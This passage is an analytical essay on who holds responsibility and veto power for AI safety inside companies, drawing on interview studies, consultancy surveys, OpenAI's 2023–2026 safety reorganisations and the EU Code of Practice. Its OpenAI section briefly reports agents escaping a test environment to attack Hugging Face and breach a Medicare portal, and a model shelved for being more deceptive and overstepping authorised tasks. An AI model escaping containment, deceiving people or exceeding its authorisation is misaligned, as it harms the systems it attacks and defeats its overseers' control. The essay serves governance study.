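In late 2019, people often did responsible AI work in their spare time. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations. Eleven were volunteering on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One said that raising the subject of unfair algorithms led colleagues to ask, "Whose job is this?" Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

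Most commonly, nobody was accountable, and work was missed because people were unsure of their roles. A few organisations had begun to share accountability among the teams that handled a product from design to release, with procedures for holding each team to its commitments. Interviewees hoped this would spread to every part of product development. Most also wanted a compulsory review before any new feature was released.

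The distributed accountability these practitioners had in mind demanded more than telling everybody to care about safety. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held afterwards, several groups also wanted a veto at many levels, from individual employees to oversight committees and board members, with nobody able to overrule a decision to stop. Similarly, in the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, any of three offices can hold up a submarine's certification.

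The people who expressed these hopes already cared about the subject, since the researchers recruited partly by asking interviewees to recommend others. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

Since then, companies have created many of the missing jobs. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2019 to 2022 often described lone advocates who discovered bias by chance or started informal checks after a chat with a colleague. Studies since 2023 describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts who do this work officially. Some companies have regular procedures for testing fairness, and some include good documentation in employees' performance targets.

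Part of this apparent change could come from researchers talking to different people. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

A new job title such as "responsible AI engineer" shows that a company pays someone to do the work, but not how the company has organized it. The engineer could work in a central unit or in a product team, and could have the power to stop a launch or only to write a memo about it.

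### Responsibility without authority

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. According to Deng and colleagues, responsible AI teams are short of staff, and companies tend to assign their software engineers to building models. Product teams often set the timetable and budget for the checks on their own products, which leaves time only for superficial checks. The space shuttle programme had similar control over the funding of the people who checked its work. Senior managers often resist fixes that would cost money or delay a product launch. Some practitioners burn out, and others choose work with better resources.

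Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, a product team could decline to work with the ethics team, which had no power to insist on a review. Others asked for advice so close to launch that there was time or support for only a few fixes. Sometimes the ethics team asked for a delay and the manager in charge refused. These companies had separate ethics teams, but product managers still made the decisions.

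Financial incentives can also weaken checks on AI systems. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, in jobs ranging from customer support to cyber security. Participants said that company bonuses often depended on targets such as certifying a system, which gave employees a financial reason to pass it. Some outside auditors discussed their findings with the company before they wrote the official report. A senior data analyst described giving executives several versions of a model with different trade-offs between profit and bias, and said the executives chose mainly by their financial targets.

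In that last case, the analyst reported the bias to executives who could have acted on it but preferred the profit, so better communication would not have changed the result. A safety unit with a veto might have changed it, but only if those executives could not overrule the unit.

Deng and colleagues recommend that companies name who is responsible for outcomes, give them staff and explicit authority over decisions, and set up a route for raising concerns. They also want safety checks to be part of existing product reviews, because managers under pressure easily drop a separate process. They leave open how a startup could afford this, and small companies reported even more difficulty than large ones in getting support.

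Practitioners also warn about "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up committees and paperwork to satisfy regulators and carries on as before. Researchers have proposed boards to review algorithms, but few companies have one, and the boards that exist often lack clear authority.

Practitioners reported more success when they could cite a legal requirement or a customer's request. In two of the studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. An insurer that asks its AI supplier for test results may therefore strengthen the supplier's own safety staff, who can tell their managers that a contract depends on the tests.

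### Engineers who think it is someone else's job

Formal roles do not remove the need for other employees to report what they notice. AI professionals in a study by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) thought that everyone should speak up about bias but expected that not everyone would. According to Deng and colleagues, they also named unreasonable deadlines as one of the main obstacles to work on bias. People who notice a problem may therefore stay silent because they have no time to look into it, which is a simpler explanation than the bystander effect.

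For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers and researchers, 26 of them men, from companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily accepted that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone else should deal with it, usually someone outside their own team.

One participant whose tools had many possible uses compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. He did not see how he could prevent a customer from making a pipe with it and turning the pipe into a gun barrel. Another had used open-source parts to build a machine translation demonstration. He did not take full responsibility for the parts, and he thought any client that deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased translations. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients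 was glad that programme managers dealt with the users.

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing how the others work. Modularity helps large teams build complicated systems, but they think engineers also learn from it to treat the people affected by a product as a detail for someone else in the chain to handle.

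According to the University of Michigan, research by Cech found that engineers who saw technical work as strongly separate from social concerns were less likely to think that dealing with bias was part of their job. An earlier study of developers, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that they passed the main responsibility to the user, regardless of how responsible they themselves felt.

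The engineers were partly right, because someone who publishes a general tool cannot control every use of it. Widder and Nafus accept this and do not ask engineers to foresee every harm. They propose "located accountability", in which people answer for the relationships they have and can influence, such as those with suppliers and customers. The translation engineer could check the parts he chose and tell clients which biases he found.

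One reported example is useful for comparing central and embedded safety. A client asked an engineer's team for software to track garment workers' movements, and called the project "object tracking". In the training videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the system would report them as doing nothing when they took a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

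The engineer recognised the problem because she was handling the data. A central reviewer who read only the project's title might well have approved it. But her team stopped the project by quietly neglecting it, so a more determined client, or a manager who noticed the delay, could have kept it going.

At another company, executives cancelled two large contracts over ethical concerns, and an engineer on the team learned of it from an announcement. He agreed with the decision but wished he had been able to take part. The company had used its central authority without hearing from at least one person who knew the product.

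The same tendency appears between departments. In the interviews by McCormack and colleagues, some departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance and thought another department should make sure they followed the rules. They saw the paperwork as a distraction from their real work. Ten of the 15 participants said their organisations needed clearer lines of responsibility. Three mentioned new AI councils or steering committees with members from several departments.

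Ten also said they had to trust other companies' compliance blindly, and that even visiting a supplier would not be enough to tell whether its controls were sound. Some were certain that the provider of an AI system was accountable for it, while others thought accountability was unclear when several companies had contributed data and software. Interviewees in studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed described the same lack of visibility, which researchers call an "accountability horizon".

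*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists shared responsibility within an organisation as one of the conditions that make accountability impossible. It cites Widder and Nafus among its evidence, so it does not independently confirm their findings. At least one of Widder and Nafus's interviews also suggests a narrower problem, that companies may not assign each person a share of the responsibility. The participant said nobody senior had told him to think about responsible AI or given him time for it. Other participants did fill in ethics assessments, but found that some questions went beyond what they knew or had the authority to answer.

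### A company with more than 50 businesses

Many companies that use AI are much less unified than an AI laboratory. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. The paper does not name the company, but five of its nine authors work for LVMH, the French luxury group, and the other four are at Stanford University.

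Each business unit had its own data systems and made its own decisions about AI. The group's charter set out principles for every unit, such as fairness, privacy and explainability, and each unit had to work out how to comply. In 2024, the group was still developing a way to check whether units complied.

The project ran from June 2024 to May 2025. Company staff chose which AI systems to examine, giving priority to widely used or high-risk ones, such as systems that recommend products or forecast sales. The researchers interviewed people at group level and in the business units, collected written answers and reviewed documents. They looked at nine subjects, including reliability, privacy and accountability.

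They found that the charter's influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit was keen on the subject. Some units measured fairness when evaluating a model, while others measured only performance. The group supplied tools for testing fairness and explaining decisions, but teams often did not know which measures mattered for their system.

Oversight of risk was just as uneven. There was often no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project, and a unit might deal with a problem after launch without telling the rest of the group. The group had helped develop more than half of the AI systems in use, so if one unit found a fault in a shared system and corrected only its own version, the others could go on using the faulty one.

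Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose dividing the work into three layers.

| Layer | Who is in charge | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | The group | Set principles and minimum practices; supply documentation templates and a checklist for spotting high-risk systems; define roles |
| Central advice | Specialist teams at group level | Provide training and testing tools; collect brief reports; hear about problems with shared systems |
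| Local implementation | Business units | Apply the tools; monitor and review their own systems; report incidents |

The proposal resembles hub-and-spoke, except that the centre does not place its own safety staff in the units. Under its principle of "visibility over control", the group should know where its businesses use AI and how they evaluate it, without supervising every decision. None of the listed tasks gives the centre the power to stop a system. This arrangement may be enough for software that recommends handbags, since a bad recommendation does little damage and the unit can switch the software off, but it would be a weak safeguard for a system that could seriously injure someone before the group read the incident report.

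The researchers proposed these layers from the project but did not test whether they reduced harm. They had no direct access to the systems' code or data, and did not measure the models' fairness or reliability themselves. The findings about uneven oversight are fairly credible, because the company's own employees put their names to an unflattering account. The case for the three layers needs more caution, because the company had asked for a structure that would suit its decentralised organisation, and the project was therefore not a neutral comparison with central control.

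The study also left out AI systems that the units bought from other companies, so it shows how a central office can lose track of work inside its own group, but not how a deployer should share safety work with an outside developer.

### Surveys of who is in charge

Consulting and auditing firms have surveyed many more companies, usually with shorter questions. They also sell services in this area, so they have an interest in finding that companies need help. PwC (2025) reported which teams lead responsible AI work. McKinsey's 2025 survey, summarised by Board Agenda, covered who oversees AI governance. Schellman's *New Report* (2026) covered who decides which AI products to buy and adopt.

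| Survey | Who answered | Role in question | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 310 US business leaders | Leading responsible AI work | 56% said first-line teams, such as IT, engineering, data and AI |
| McKinsey, in Board Agenda | 1,491 people in 101 countries | Being responsible for overseeing AI governance | 28% of those whose organisations use AI said the chief executive |
| Schellman | Organisations | Deciding on AI purchases and adoption | 42% said the chief information officer or head of IT |

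All three answers could be true of one company. Its engineers might do the safety work, its head of IT might choose the products, and its chief executive might oversee both. The figures therefore do not show whether companies are centralising AI safety or spreading it out. Even the 56% in PwC's survey is compatible with a three-lines-of-defence model, in which a separate function checks the operating teams.

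Schellman objects that in most organisations where one executive chooses AI products, that executive is also held accountable when a product fails. The responsible person is easy to identify, but nobody independent checks their decisions.

Some of the firms also worry about too much central review. PwC says committees are useful early on but become a bottleneck if they have to review every AI system. In Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, a representative of the consultancy Grant Thornton says central review bodies become overwhelmed and slow the work without reducing risk. He recommends setting policy and risk criteria centrally and delegating the assessments. Executives can see the delays themselves, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the reviews reduce risk, because a review that works may leave no incident to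 count.

Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. In Grant Thornton's (2026) survey, 78% of executives lacked strong confidence that their company could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. In the same survey, 54% of chief operating officers blamed governance and compliance for disappointing results from AI, compared with 29% of chief information and technology officers. If a survey questions only one executive per company, its results may partly reflect that person's role.

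Smith (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, warns that making something "everyone's responsibility" can leave nobody responsible unless the company deliberately assigns accountability. She would build that accountability into managers' authority, performance reviews and rights to make decisions. Her evidence is a survey of 2,891 European leaders about inclusive workplace culture, which she applies to AI by analogy. The survey evidence fits what the engineers told Widder and Nafus, but it does not test her idea on AI systems.

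The figure closest to a comparison of structures comes from a McKinsey survey of about 500 organisations, run from December 2025 to January 2026. According to the website State of AI, organisations with a clearly accountable function for responsible AI had an average "maturity" score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for the rest. The website attributes the 0.8-point difference to having a named owner.

That conclusion is too strong, because organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI also reported higher scores. A company with more money could afford both a dedicated owner and better procedures, and the owner might add little. The score measures how developed a company's governance is, not how often its AI harms people. And an "accountable function" could be a central safety unit or the engineering department, so a company could not use even a true gain of 0.8 points to choose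 between them.

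## OpenAI's changes to its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has publicly and repeatedly reorganised its safety work. From 2023 it set up at least four teams to deal with the risks of advanced AI, and by early 2026 it had closed three. In July 2026 it put its safety staff under the same vice-president as its researchers. Over the next few months it paused some training and shelved a model it had planned to release. A record like this one, with dates and names, gives a better idea of who can stop a model than surveys about job titles do.

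### Three teams that closed

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, the decision Ball suspected was healthy. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

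The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready. OpenAI moved the team's members elsewhere in the company.

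Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people formed in September 2024, explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the group. The company described this as routine reorganisation and made the group's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

The three closed teams did research, gave advice and handled communication, and none of them could delay a product. Even so, their closures are often cited together as evidence that OpenAI was dismantling its safety checks. Leike complained mainly about a lack of resources, which the separate budget that Woods recommends for safety departments might have fixed.

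The fourth team, Preparedness, was closer to a check. OpenAI formed it in October 2023 to test whether models could contribute to catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons. Although the testers had their own team, they did not control the launch schedule. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush testing of a new model, GPT-4o, in about a week because executives had already set the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

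### Who could stop a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the rules for releasing models that might cause severe harm. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

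The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can also make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". In effect, the group is a central safety function that can only advise, and the person it advises is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It is hard to know how freely the board would overrule the chief executive. In November 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman for not being candid with it, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That experience may well make later directors more cautious.

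Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish between recommending a stop and being able to order one in *Who Can Say No?*. They want companies to name the person responsible for each important decision, and to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. Otherwise, they write, that power "is a claim, not a fact". By this standard, the April 2025 framework was a step backwards in one respect, because OpenAI made safety drills a lower priority and favoured continuously attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses.

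OpenAI required adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, but only a model with "Critical" capability, the top level, also needed them during development. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025, so its strictest checks came at the end of the process.

### The merger of July 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still listed the head of safety systems and the head of Preparedness as separate posts. Two months later, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

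A merger like this has practical advantages. If testers find that a model deceives its users, Glaese can tell researchers to fix it immediately, without persuading another department. She will probably also hear about the problem earlier. Dekker and Ball would expect safety staff to learn more when they work beside the people training the model.

The objection to Jain's position is that she may also have to deliver the model on time. The investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident wanted the people who set technical requirements to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Her role is closer to the arrangement they criticised, because her manager is responsible for research as well as safety.

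Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so the change was not a sudden loss of independence.

### Is there still a Preparedness team?

On 17 August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the Preparedness team's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned share sale.

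OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), who all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called the head of safety. Constantin published the denial above the original article and admitted that the outlet should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

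In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, and neither describes OpenAI as abandoning safety work. The accounts disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team.

The denial deserves considerable weight because it is on the record and answers the most serious worry, which is that the owner of cyber risk, for example, would report to whoever was building the next cyber product. The people under review would then control the checks on their own work. If all the risk owners report to Jain, they share a manager whose job is safety, and the arrangement looks more like hub-and-spoke, or the separate reporting line that Hopkins proposes. It falls short of his proposal mainly because Jain's own manager also runs research.

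It is unclear who puts the evidence together. Constantin argued that no single team now saw all of it. Suppose a model is fairly good at breaking into computers and fairly good at improving AI software. The specialist in each area might not be alarmed, but a model with both abilities might be able to steal the computing power it needs to improve itself. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could notice this, but whether they would depends on how much time and staff they have for comparing results across subjects.

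### The August pause

On 18 August, the day of the denial, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, and had put its largest planned run on hold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the large run would wait while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards.

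OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable models in training, which used about 20% extra computing power. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it.

Under the framework, the chief executive or a designate formally had the final say on the pause. Pachocki, a research leader, explained it publicly. This fits the idea that safety decisions work better when the people running the research take responsibility for them. It is not evidence that safety staff had gained power, since Pachocki was already one of the company's most senior people.

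OpenAI had a second reason to pause. It suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The existing rules therefore called for safeguards during development, whoever the safety staff reported to.

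### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of OpenAI stopping a product came on 28 September. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

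In this case the head of safety gave a test result as the reason for the decision, which is what one would hope to see from a safety function with influence. But her explanation does not show who made the decision. Jain may have made it as the chief executive's designate, or she may have made a recommendation that Altman accepted. If he could have released the model over her objection, the episode is better evidence of his judgement that month than of the strength of her position.

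The stop was also fairly short. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Delaying by some weeks still costs money when competitors are releasing models, but it is a much easier decision than cancelling a product line.

In July 2025, a year before the merger, Altman had already postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI could evidently delay a release under the earlier structure too.

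### A veto over training

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the main check from release to training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI wanted such documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs could continue, but called full safety cases an aspiration because new abilities in AI models are hard to predict.

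The guidelines are much more detailed than the older framework about who can object. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, writes that before this review, someone looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond.

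| Question | Releasing a model (April 2025 framework) | Training a model (September 2026 guidelines) |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenges the evidence? | The Safety Advisory Group | The writer of the dissent report, then the senior reviewers |
| Who can say no? | The chief executive or a designate | Any one of the senior reviewers |
| Who oversees the decision? | The board, which can reverse it | Internal bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can inspect the safety case |

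On paper, this gives the head of safety a power that the Safety Advisory Group never had. It resembles the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, where three offices each have a veto. The dissent report is also useful because a hostile reading of the evidence makes it less likely that three reviewers of the same safety case will all miss the same mistake, the common-mode failure that Sagan warned about.

Vetoes can also stop sound runs. If three reviewers each wrongly stopped one sound run in twenty, judging independently, together they would stop about one in seven. A company unwilling to accept this could abolish the veto, or it could instead appoint reviewers who seldom object, which outsiders would be less likely to notice.

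The reporting lines add to this worry, because Jain would be overruling her own manager if she vetoed a run that Glaese wanted. In SUBSAFE, the technical authority and the safety office do not work for the programme manager. Jain's veto would be stronger if Glaese had no say over her pay and promotion, or if the board had to approve her dismissal.

The guidelines also demand more of embedded safety. Leaders of a training run would be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and ifeng (凤凰网) says this would count in their performance reviews. Practitioners often complain that bonuses reward launches but not safety work, so the reviews could change behaviour even if nobody ever used a veto.

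In the intercom experiment, waiting for somebody else to act delayed help. One rule addresses this diffusion of responsibility by automatically pausing the training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. Somebody then has to take responsibility for restarting it.

OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations when it published them, and it expected to revise them. They are therefore better evidence of what the company thought was missing than of its practices at the time.

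### Safeguards by stage

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal use, and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training in the research stage takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

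Rosenbacke and colleagues would call this technical control. They use "institutional control" for whether identifiable people have enough information, authority, independence and time to use the technical control. The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, and an engineer who has to ask a vice-president first may lose an hour. The automatic stop doesn't need permission from anyone working to a deadline.

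Dividing the work by stage also makes gaps in authority easier to find. The September guidelines cover training, and the 2025 framework mainly covers release. Between those stages, employees use a new model on the company's own systems, where it can do damage before anyone has sought approval to release it. OpenAI lists alignment tests and close monitoring for this period. Anyone judging how strong these checks are would also want to know who can withdraw a model that hundreds of engineers depend on.

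In early October, before OpenAI published this account, a former safety lead at the company asked for more caution over releases and called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

### Outsiders inside the company

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring, partly in a secure room on its premises. The protocols for this work cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

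Several safety researchers told NPR that this was much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Apollo Research said its assessors had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them but was not on an approved list.

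The approved list seems the most serious of these limits. Outsiders can often find faults in a model by testing it, but they need employees to tell them which tests the company skipped or which warning a manager ignored. An assessor would want to meet someone like the engineer who discovered that "object tracking" meant timing garment workers' breaks, but she might not want to speak if her employer had to know first.

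OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the access over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list and could seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Some restrictions are reasonable, since assessors with full access could leak trade secrets or details of security weaknesses. But a company could protect that information without choosing who is interviewed, for example by letting assessors pick employees at random and checking only what the assessors publish.

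The assessors' influence comes from what they can report. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that outside evaluators of AI companies can generally ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Publication can still have an effect, as with a METR report on another developer that NPR mentions, which prompted calls for new laws. But publication usually works more slowly than a veto, and it may come too late if the danger lies in a training run already under way.

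### Two ways to read the record

A critic could argue that embedding safety in research weakened independent judgement at OpenAI. The head of safety left, his successor reported to someone who also ran research, and within weeks the company had split the assessment of catastrophic risks by subject while preparing to sell shares. If the critic is right, we would expect safety staff to object less often after July, or managers to overrule them more often.

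A defender of the merger could argue that it put safety staff in a position to stop work. After the merger, the company paused its largest training run, accepted a 20% computing overhead for monitoring, shelved a model because of test results and proposed giving the head of safety a veto.

The merger cannot have caused the Hugging Face attack, because the agents behind it had begun evading their restrictions in May, when OpenAI still had separate heads of safety systems and Preparedness. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Neither case is strong evidence against separate departments, though, because the strictest rules at the time applied mainly at release and gave the safety staff no veto.

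The second reading is also too strong. The merger changed who managed the safety staff, but the proposal to give their head a veto came in the September guidelines. OpenAI could have given the same veto to a fully separate department, as the Navy does with SUBSAFE. If OpenAI has become better at stopping dangerous work, that may be due more to the formal power to stop it than to where the safety staff sit in the organisation.

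Even this is uncertain, because so much changed at once. Suppose OpenAI really did stop more work after July than before. The increase could be written as

change in stops = structure + incidents + capabilities + leadership + share sale

Each term on the right is the effect of one change during the same few months. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm would probably pause training under any structure. Astra reached a level that already required stronger safeguards. Jain may be more or less cautious than Heidecke. The share sale could make OpenAI more or less willing to stop, since investors want new products but also dislike lawsuits. With one total and five unknowns, infinitely many combinations fit, including some in which the merger made OpenAI less willing to stop.

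The number of stops is a poor measure because it rises both when checks improve and when models become more dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to order a stop. If OpenAI published every serious safety objection since 2024, with its date, who raised it, who answered it and whether the plan changed, outsiders could see whether objections became rarer or less effective after July. They would learn most by comparing objections about models of similar ability from before the Hugging Face attack became known with those from after the alarm had subsided.

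## Safety structures at other AI companies, and the rules for them

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that its history shows little about how AI developers usually divide the job. Its competitors have published some details of who approves a new model and who reviews that decision. An EU code also sets out the safety roles a large developer should fill, and these closely resemble a structure that banks have used for about two decades.

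### Three lines of defence in an AI company

The three-lines-of-defence model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began recommending it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would do what at an AI developer. Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and now wants to sell it.

The research and product teams are the first line and are responsible for the risk. The researcher who led the project has to find out whether the model could help criminals break into computers, and reduce that danger. Responsibility runs up through the managers to one executive, such as the chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting the top job between executives because this can dilute responsibility.

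The second line consists of a risk office and the legal and compliance staff. They might write the testing procedure, point out a kind of attack the researchers had not considered, and question a result that looks too reassuring. A chief risk officer runs the process and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Internal audit, the third line, checks everyone else's work and reports directly to the board, whose outside directors work part-time and would otherwise depend on what executives tell them. The auditors might find, for example, that the researchers tested an earlier version of the model, or that nobody in the risk office read the results.

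Like embedded safety, this structure leaves the safety work with the people who build the product, but it adds two groups to monitor them, neither of which has a veto. Schuett counts a legal team as second line only if it has no power to decide, so the risk office can object to the release, but an executive or the board would have to stop it.

Schuett would generally not use an AI company's technical safety team as the second line of defence, because such teams rarely see risk management as their job. He would also have large technology companies extend their existing risk departments to cover AI, because adding a new department could spread responsibility too thinly. But the existing departments mostly deal with business risks such as lawsuits, and could easily end up like the safety staff in the Columbia accident, who lacked the technical capability to challenge the shuttle programme.

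### When each line relies on the others

Critics say the model gives companies a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya, who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

In the example, the researcher might skip a slow, expensive test, expecting the risk office to ask for it if it matters. The risk office receives a report that looks complete and approves it. Internal audit then confirms that the risk office reviewed the report, and nobody runs the test.

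Schuett describes the same weakness in general terms, warning that risk staff may not realise they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. He also cites Arndorfer and Minto, who found that companies often rewarded operating teams for profit more than for caution, and that risk staff tended to be too close to those teams or to lack the skills to challenge them.

Schuett replies that these are reasons to improve the model rather than abandon it. He has a point, because the three lines have different tasks, whereas Sagan's guards all had the same one and could each leave it to the others. The test in the example goes missing mainly because all three lines rely on one report. Letting the risk office run some of its own tests would probably help more than adding the fourth line some scholars have proposed.

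Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defence model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations used the model, but companies may keep it simply because regulators expect them to. The closest evidence he found was a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. Those managers may have felt safer because they had just passed an audit, even if the risk had not fallen.

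### The four roles in the EU Code

In 2022, neither the large technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the three lines. Three years later, independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a similar division of roles into the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Developers of the most capable models can choose to follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter a minimum standard that went far beyond industry practice.

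The Code divides responsibility for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four roles.

| Role | Main task | Who would normally fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risk and respond to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and the managers under them |
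| Support and monitoring | Carry out risk assessments; help the owners and watch their work | An executive who is not in charge of research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the whole process is adequate | Internal audit or something similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

A company can divide the roles differently, but if it follows this arrangement, it is presumed to have met this part of the Code. The separation in the third row matters most for the choice between central and embedded safety. Researchers remain responsible for the risks they create, but someone who doesn't share their deadlines assesses those risks. Hopkins and the Columbia investigators asked for a similar separation.

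The Code is less specific about stopping a release. A company that signs it promises to go ahead with a release only if it judges the risk acceptable, but none of the four roles comes with an explicit veto. The company must review at least once a year whether its safety framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, so the regulator can see more than the public.

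OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign at all.

### How OpenAI fills the roles

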